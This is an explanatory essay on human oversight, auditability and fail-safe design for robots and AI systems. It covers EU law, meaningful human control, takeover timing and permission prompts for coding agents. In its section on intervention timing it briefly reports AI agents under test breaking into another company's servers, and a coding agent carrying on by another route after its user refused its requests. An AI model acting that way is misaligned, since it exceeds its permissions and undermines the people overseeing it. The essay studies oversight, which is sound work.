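# Human control, auditability and fail-safe design in robots and AI systems: what they require and where they conflict with autonomy and self-improvement

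## What the requirements say and where they come from

Laws, technical standards and professional codes require human control, auditability and fail-safe design in robots and AI systems. Human control means that people can take over from the machine. Auditability means that an outsider can work out afterwards what it did and why. Fail-safe design means that a fault or a stop command leaves it in a condition that harms nobody. Many of the same texts also forbid a system to change itself, or protect itself against interference, without prior human evaluation. These requirements are fairly easy to meet for a machine that repeats one motion behind a fence, harder for one that acts on its own, and harder still for one that learns.

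Suppose a company uses a mobile robot to carry pallets around a warehouse where people also work. Every night, the robot's software adjusts its routes and speeds based on that day's runs. In March the robot takes a certain corner slowly. By May it takes the corner fast, and one afternoon it breaks a worker's leg. The accident raises the questions of who could have stopped the robot, who can reconstruct what it did and which version of its software it was running, who approved the new speed, and who pays for the injury.

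The preamble to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), describes machinery that works on defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

### Terms

Human oversight means that people assigned to a system monitor it and intervene to reduce harm. A supervisor who must approve each of the robot's trips is in the loop, while one who lets it drive and steps in when needed is on the loop. Meaningful human control is stricter. It requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone can trace its outcomes to a person who understood the system. A supervisor who clicks "approve" four hundred times a shift is in the loop but may have no meaningful control, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

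When a part breaks or someone presses stop, a fail-safe robot must reach and hold a harmless condition called its safe state. For a pallet carrier, this is probably standing still with the load lowered. Stopping would be dangerous for an aircraft in flight, so its designers make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Stop authority is the legal or organisational power to order a halt, which the worker nearest the stop button may not have.

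An audit log is a record of inputs, outputs, software versions and human interventions that an investigator can use to reconstruct events. A faithful explanation describes what produced a decision rather than offering a plausible story about it.

Self-modification covers any change a system makes to its own behaviour, code or training, from the robot's nightly adjustments to a program that rewrites its own software. A regulator can approve a predetermined change plan, which lists future changes with test methods and limits. Under EU law, an unplanned change after sale is a substantial modification if it affects a product's compliance or intended purpose, and it triggers a new assessment. A corrigible system does not resist when people correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

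### The argument and its disputed premise

The case for the requirements is that people are answerable for what machines do, but can be answerable only for what they can foresee, check and correct. It follows that nobody should use a machine whose actions people cannot foresee, check or correct, so control, auditability and safe failure are conditions of use rather than optional extras.

Few of the people who write these codes dispute that humans are responsible for what robots do. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) treats robots as tools and holds that when a robot breaks the law, legal and moral responsibility always falls on one or more human beings. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution on what future legislation should contain, holds that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage".

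The second step is weaker than it looks. The Parliament had some legal basis for it. It noted that existing liability rules cover cases where a court can trace the robot's act to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, and it worried that these rules would not cover learning robots, which are partly unpredictable. But the same resolution describes strict liability, under which the injured party must prove the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, but not that anyone could have foreseen the harm.

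The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (USACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, went further. Its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) says institutions should answer for their algorithms' decisions even where nobody can feasibly explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. A court could therefore make the warehouse company pay for the broken leg although nobody on its staff could have predicted the corner. The second step seems right about blame but wrong about payment.

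If someone will pay for injuries either way, the reason for insisting on human control has to be that it prevents them. Critics dispute that human control makes the system safer. The Parliament called control "essential" without explaining why.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation imagines a forklift with an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes just in time. The example shows why one might believe that human control makes machines safer, but it is easy to imagine the opposite case. Engineers fit automatic brakes because drivers sometimes react too late, and a driver who can override the brake can also override it wrongly. Whether the system or the driver fails more often is an empirical question,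 and the answer very likely differs from one kind of machine to another.

Auditability and fail-safe design depend much less on this premise. A log of the robot's speeds helps engineers repair it whether or not a supervisor could have reacted in time, and a robot that stops harmlessly when a sensor fails is safer even when nobody is watching.

### From Asimov's laws to the principles of 2017

Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in the 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov wrote the laws as a fictional device, but Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) credits him with establishing that principles should govern robots,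 and notes that many later lists respond directly to his. Designers still argue over his ranking of obedience above self-preservation.

The problem with the laws is that they place duties on the robot. Robin Murphy and David Woods partly corrected this in 2009 with three laws of their own. The first, which the Robohub list reproduces, forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the combined system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two still place duties on the robot.

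In September 2010, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's robotics research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a retreat where participants drafted five principles "for robotics (not robots)". Boden and colleagues give practical objections to Asimov's laws, among them that no robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm. Their main objection is that any law must apply to the humans who design and use robots, rather than to the robots.

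The fifth EPSRC principle adds that anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a given robot. The EPSRC group suggested a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person would know where to start looking. The five principles contain no general duty of human control. Off-switches come up only once, in the commentary, as an example of how a designer might respect the law and people's rights.

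The motives behind the document were mixed. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the research council feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. By her account, the academics insisted that robots are not responsible parties, knowing this would annoy some of their colleagues.

Three more texts followed within weeks of each other in early 2017. The USACM statement of 12 January adds auditability, which means that institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them when they suspect harm. USACM was concerned more with decisions about credit, jobs and schooling than with robots. The statement only "encouraged" explanations, so an institution could comply by keeping a good record of a decision that it cannot explain.

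The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California that January. Of its 23 principles, number 16 concerns human control and number 22 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself again. Under principle 22, systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", though the principle does not specify the measures. None of the earlier lists had covered such systems.

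The European Parliament's resolution, adopted on 16 February, considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". It also wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to each decision. It said that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can comprehend. That is a far stronger demand than the American one. An annex with a model licence for designers adds kill switches and reversibility, the ability to undo the robot's last action or sequence of actions.

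The two statements about human control differ a good deal. Under Principle 16 in the Future of Life Institute list, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI systems. A warehouse manager who decided in January that a robot may set its own speeds has arguably met this principle. To meet the Parliament's wording, someone must also be able to take over when the robot reaches a corner in May.

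### The law in December 2026

None of those texts is binding. The binding rules with the widest reach are two European regulations and a third that amended both in the summer of 2026.

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act bans some practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and transparency duties on a further group, and places no duties on the rest. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities.

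A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems carry duties on oversight (Article 14), logging and robustness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

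The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
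| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in products (Annex I); latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The main reason for the delay was missing standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Anyone building a high-risk system today is therefore working from the text of the law, mostly without the technical detail.

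A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the European Union extended this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers most machines with moving parts, including the warehouse robot. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transitional period, as BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, explains in *The new European Machinery Regulation*. Machines placed on the market before that date still fall under the old directive.

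The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly alongside the product law, so a robot's maker would have had to satisfy both. Under Section B, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles apply in full. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk duties into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

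The trade unions dislike this. Their article in Social Europe describes a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has no AI-specific duties equivalent to the Act's. The delay is real, but the move to Section B did not cause it. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the Act's duties would have applied to it from the same day in August 2028. The unions do have a point about the content of the duties, which the move made uncertain because nobody has seen the delegated acts.

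The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI in the meantime. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour, among other products. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover risks that arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, says the new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery provide for a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

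The amendment also rewrote the definition of "safety component", a less visible change that may matter more to the warehouse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new test as narrower. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. Software intended solely for performance optimisation or convenience does not count, but a component still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people.

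The robot's person detector clearly meets that definition. It is less clear whether the software that learns routes and speeds does, because its purpose is to move pallets faster and it arguably did not malfunction when it sped the robot up at the corner. A lawyer for the manufacturer could argue that this software was never a high-risk system, even though speeding up led to the worker's broken leg.

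## Deciding which decisions a person must control

Putting a robot under human control starts with a list of the decisions it makes. A warehouse robot chooses which pallet to fetch next, which route to take and how fast to corner, and it brakes when someone steps out. Every night it also decides what speeds to use the next day, which is easy to leave off the list because the decision causes no immediate movement.

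For each decision, the builder or buyer can have a person approve it in advance (in the loop), veto it while the system acts (on the loop), review it afterwards, or only set the limits within which the system decides. The last two options have no settled names. The law article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses "off the loop" for systems without human involvement or oversight, but that term fits poorly when a manager has set a robot's speed limit in advance. Some people would describe that manager as "over the loop", though others use that phrase for a supervisor who can step in.

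Which option suits a decision depends mostly on reversibility, severity, speed and contestability. If someone can easily undo the decision, reviewing it afterwards is usually enough. If a mistake could kill or maim, there is a strong case for requiring approval in advance. Often, though, the decision must be made too quickly for that. A robot moving at two metres a second travels three metres in the second and a half a supervisor takes to notice a problem and react, so nobody can usefully approve its braking. People may want to contest some decisions that affect them. If the robot's software also reports workers who block its path, those workers need someone who can hear their side and has the power to drop the matter.

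In the warehouse, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which pallet to fetch next | Review afterwards | Cheap to undo |
| Emergency braking | Limits set in advance | Too fast to approve or veto |
| Speed at a corner | Limits set in advance | Too fast, and a mistake can injure |
| Adopting new speeds overnight | Approval | A mistake can injure, and there is time to think |
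| Restarting after a stop | Approval | Someone may still be in the way |
| Reporting a worker | Approval, with an appeal | The worker may contest it |

A supervisor watching the robot drive, which is how people tend to picture human control, could probably have done very little at the corner. Someone who read the proposed speeds in April, with a whole day to think about them, could have prevented the accident. But with this kind of review, the robot improves only as fast as someone reads the proposals, and a manager who gets a new list every morning may well stop reading it by June. Capping the corner speed once and letting the robot learn freely below the cap takes much less attention, but it only protects against dangers that somebody thought of in advance.

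### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what a person should do in a system before requiring one. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether adding a person helped. They say regulators often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human without asking whether the human can make up for them. They cite a count by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty US government policies that require some kind of human oversight or involvement.

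"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles a person may play in an automated decision system. The person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. The person may also slow the system down, help users interact with it, be kept on to preserve jobs, or merely show that somebody has done something.

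These roles call for different people. Whoever stands at a robot's stop button should react quickly, but when a person approves high-frequency trades in order to delay them, her slowness is useful. Some of the roles serve purposes other than accuracy. For example, a rule that protects doctors' jobs may leave patients worse off if the doctors overrule a better system.

Michigan's unemployment agency is a good test of how well human reviewers correct errors. Its computer system, MIDAS, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Even with review, the agency was wrong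 too often to be a model of human control.

A person can also bear legal and moral responsibility for an outcome without having any real power over it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. An example would be a shift supervisor who signs for the robot each morning but cannot change its speeds.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly leaves it to companies to choose the decisions and the roles. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

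- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The overseer must be *able* to do these things, but with one exception, Article 14 does not require her to do them for any particular decision. A provider could therefore arguably comply with a system in which nobody approves anything in advance. Requiring that she be able to stay aware of automation bias is also odd, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

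The provider and deployer share the work of human oversight. Before sale, the provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2) as requiring the deployer to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority.

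The provider has to choose the oversight measures before the system reaches the deployer's workplace. A provider can specify that a trained operator should check every alert, and a deployer with nine hundred alerts a day can train and appoint its only operator to do so. Both could then claim to have done their part. A regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system this way, but without technical standards it is hard to know what counts as effective oversight.

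The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this requirement by the consequences an incorrect match can have for the person identified. It also allows one of the two to be the system's operator, so in practice the rule may add only one other reviewer.

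EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of these systems, so the waiver could exempt much of the use the rule would otherwise cover.

### A supervisor with three commands

Because of the 2026 amendment, Article 14 will not directly bind the maker of the warehouse robot, but the Machinery Regulation will. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant" (EUR-Lex, 2026). Through this function, a remote supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, and it must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

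So she cannot tell the robot to take the corner more slowly. This is reasonable, because a remote order from someone with a partial view could cause an accident. The regulation relies more on the machine and the building than on her. The robot must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when she gives an order. Somebody else therefore has to control the speeds.

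One condition may be a drafting slip. The function must allow the three actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This is sensible for a restart, but read literally, it also prevents the supervisor from stopping the machine remotely when the camera fails.

### Oversight in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, overseers deal with single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, they look at many outputs over days or weeks and can change the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Overseers in every layer repeat the same four steps of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

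One worked example is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage, and can move scans that look urgent up the radiologist's list.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologist | The output, beside the scan and the patient's history | Override it, correct the report, get a second opinion |
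| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain the model, restrict it to some patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, adverse events, departures from approved use | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Suppose the software misses a small bleed. The radiologist sees it on the scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, writes the correct report and logs the discrepancy. The safety team can learn very little from one miss. But if the monthly figures show a cluster of misses since the hospital changed scanners, the governance committee can limit the software to certain patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. If the software no longer performs as certified, a regulator can order retraining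 or withdraw its approval.

A radiologist who signs every report still doesn't control everything that matters, because software that flags suspected bleeds also influences the order in which she reads the scans. When it misses a bleed, that scan may wait behind others. She can reorder her list, but she has no reason to move up a scan that she hasn't looked at and the software hasn't flagged. By the time she finds the error, the scan has already been delayed. Only people who check how long such scans wait, across many patients, are likely to notice.

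The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This tested whether the template was usable and could expose gaps, which it did in some cases, but not whether using it reduces harm. The hiring case revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers, which is also a concern for the two-person rule. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

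### Meaningful human control

A company could put people at every layer and still have nobody who both understands the system and feels responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a definition of control meant to exclude such cases. It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the machine as part of that mechanism and derives two conditions that a system must meet.

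The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A correct answer is not enough, because the system must also be one that would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. One example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. It did very well, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A pallet robot that stops for high-visibility vests rather than for people would fail in the same way, even though it would pass every test in a warehouse where everyone wears a vest.

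The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can meet either condition without the other. If an engineer knows about the vests and accepts responsibility for the result, the robot meets the tracing condition but still fails the tracking one. Suppose instead that the robot responds properly to people, but only on a dry floor. The engineers know about this limit but assume that the warehouse is responsible for how it uses the robot. The manager accepts responsibility but believes the robot works on any floor. While the floor stays dry, the robot arguably meets the tracking condition, but it fails the tracing one because nobody both knows about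 the limit and accepts responsibility.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, since the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly culpable. Their conditions also depend heavily on the words "relevant" and "sufficient", and they admit that people can disagree about whose reasons count. Calvert (2025) argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. That criticism seems fair, but a builder can at least apply the tracing condition to the list of decisions by writing a name beside each one and asking what that person knows.

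### Autonomous weapons

The debate about meaningful human control began with weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. For these weapons, the criteria for choosing a form of control conflict. Killing someone is irreversible and as severe as a decision can be, and the target cannot contest it. These are all reasons to require approval in advance, but there may be no time for that when a missile is incoming. By 2016, more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences with human-supervised autonomous modes, according to a report that Crootof and colleagues cite.

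Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not settle which decisions a person must control in those systems. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each attack. For a missile defence system, an officer's decision to switch it on might be enough.

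States have discussed human control of weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross found broad agreement there that humans should keep control over weapons' critical functions, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. This agreement did not settle what human control means, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

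The practical proposals resemble the options for the warehouse. Calvert describes three policies from the scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. Under "boxed autonomy" a human confines the weapon to an operational box, under "denied autonomy" a human controls all critical events, and under "supervised autonomy" humans monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini would use rules to choose the form of control, based on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks.

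The main dispute over autonomous weapons is whether limits set before deployment can give humans enough control. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, holds that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each individual attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon, because they will then use it only where it behaves as they intend.

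Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person near the moment of attack, but doubt that current procedures ensure it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deployment, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that battlespace, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately. A procedure can require a general to assess all of this without ensuring that the general is able to.

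## Checking that the person can intervene in time

Assigning a decision to a person achieves little if the harm happens before she can do anything about it. A builder can check for this with one inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Timing starts when the danger arises, which may be well before any alarm sounds. All four times vary, so comparing averages isn't enough. A system passes only if a slow overseer can still stop a fast-developing accident.

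Pressing a stop button often takes less time than noticing the problem and deciding what to do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026 with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. They could see him, so most of the lost time went on deciding what to do or never thinking of the button. In other cases, noticing the problem takes longest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face blocked the attack before it knew who was behind it. Only four days later did OpenAI work out that the attackers were its own agents.

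### Taking back the wheel

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their own lane on motorways and let the driver do other things. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. If she does not respond, the car must stop itself. Except after a severe failure, it must give her at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop.

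This is probably enough for most drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers are fairly quick, but a few take far longer than the average. These studies also measure only the time until the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. By then she has started to drive, but she may not yet understand the traffic around her.

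Liang and colleagues found that a driver takes over better when she has more time than she needs, but worse when she has far too much, partly because she may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but this idea still needs testing.

Some cars give the driver far less than ten seconds to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations at the edge of what their systems could handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have reacted too late, and might well have been blamed for the outcome.

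The best protection in Regulation 157 is probably the rule that the car stops by itself if nobody takes over, rather than the ten seconds the driver gets to take over. A builder whose system fails the time test can similarly let the machine make the fast part of the decision and leave the person something slower to decide.

### Approving what a software agent does

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It can delete a folder in less than a second, so a user who only watches it can't intervene in time. The usual remedy is to make the agent ask permission and wait before it runs a command. The user then has as long as she needs to stop a harmful command, provided she notices that something is wrong with it.

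According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more others.

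Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting "auto mode", in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, replaces most of the prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer on a real project. Still, the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it, since six out of seven people approved a command they should have refused.

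The people also added very little to the classifier. It let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those.

Engineers call this approval fatigue, and the prompts are partly the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

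Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people much more careful. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of incidents were more likely to do this, even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

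Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests. The agent then carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still stayed within the limits set by those refusals.

Attention may also decline when people review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which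 would justify approving more of it and commenting less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality, so they could not rule this out.

### Why overseers miss errors

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think operators are unreliable, and then expect the same operators to watch the automation and step in when it fails. People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

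Automation bias affects people who are paying attention, too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on MRI scans of the knee. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's results under the two conditions. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias. We can't tell from that share whether the clinicians made more errors with AI than without it, and if the AI prevented more errors than it caused, patients were still better off.

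A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred studies on the broader question of whether people and AI do better together. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped where the AI was no better than the people, and hurt where it was better.

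Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. I doubt that this follows.

The comparison is between the team and either the person or the AI, whichever does better alone. If the AI improves a lot and the team improves a little, the team falls further behind the AI even though it makes better decisions than before. But the finding suggests that letting a person overrule a more accurate system tends to reduce accuracy. A builder may want the person there anyway, because catching one rare disaster can matter more than many small errors, even though it hardly changes average accuracy.

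In 2022, Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies legitimize flawed systems. Green reviewed policies and other people's experiments, so his study doesn't measure how well any particular agency's overseers perform. Still, he seems right that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

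### How many machines one person can supervise

A vehicle that needs help may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another one, and this wait counts towards the time test. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet needs help every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes one minute of a supervisor's time. Twenty vehicles would then take up an average of 20 minutes of every half hour, or 67% of her time.

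That sounds comfortable, but the requests arrive at random, and some arrive while she is busy. If their lengths also vary at random around one minute, the standard formula for a single queue gives the mean time from request to resolution:

1 minute ÷ (1 − 0.67) = about 3 minutes

Two of those minutes are waiting. To bring the total down to two minutes, the company would have to give her only 15 vehicles.

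If requests double, 40 minutes of work arrive every half hour. The queue would grow until enough vehicles were waiting for it to level off, because a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. By then, more than a quarter of the fleet would be standing still at any moment, and each request would take about six minutes to resolve.

How much the delay matters depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its remote specialist does not respond. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wrote to Markey that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. The agents only answer requests from the vehicles, on average within seconds, and the vehicle usually resolves the problem before they answer. If the agents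 had to watch the vehicles, the ratio of over 40 vehicles per agent would be alarming.

Agents who share one queue, as Waymo's do, handle requests that happen to arrive together much better than a single supervisor, because one of them is usually free. But outsiders cannot work out how busy the agents are. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without that figure, the ratio of staff to vehicles reveals very little about the staff's workload.

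### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion.

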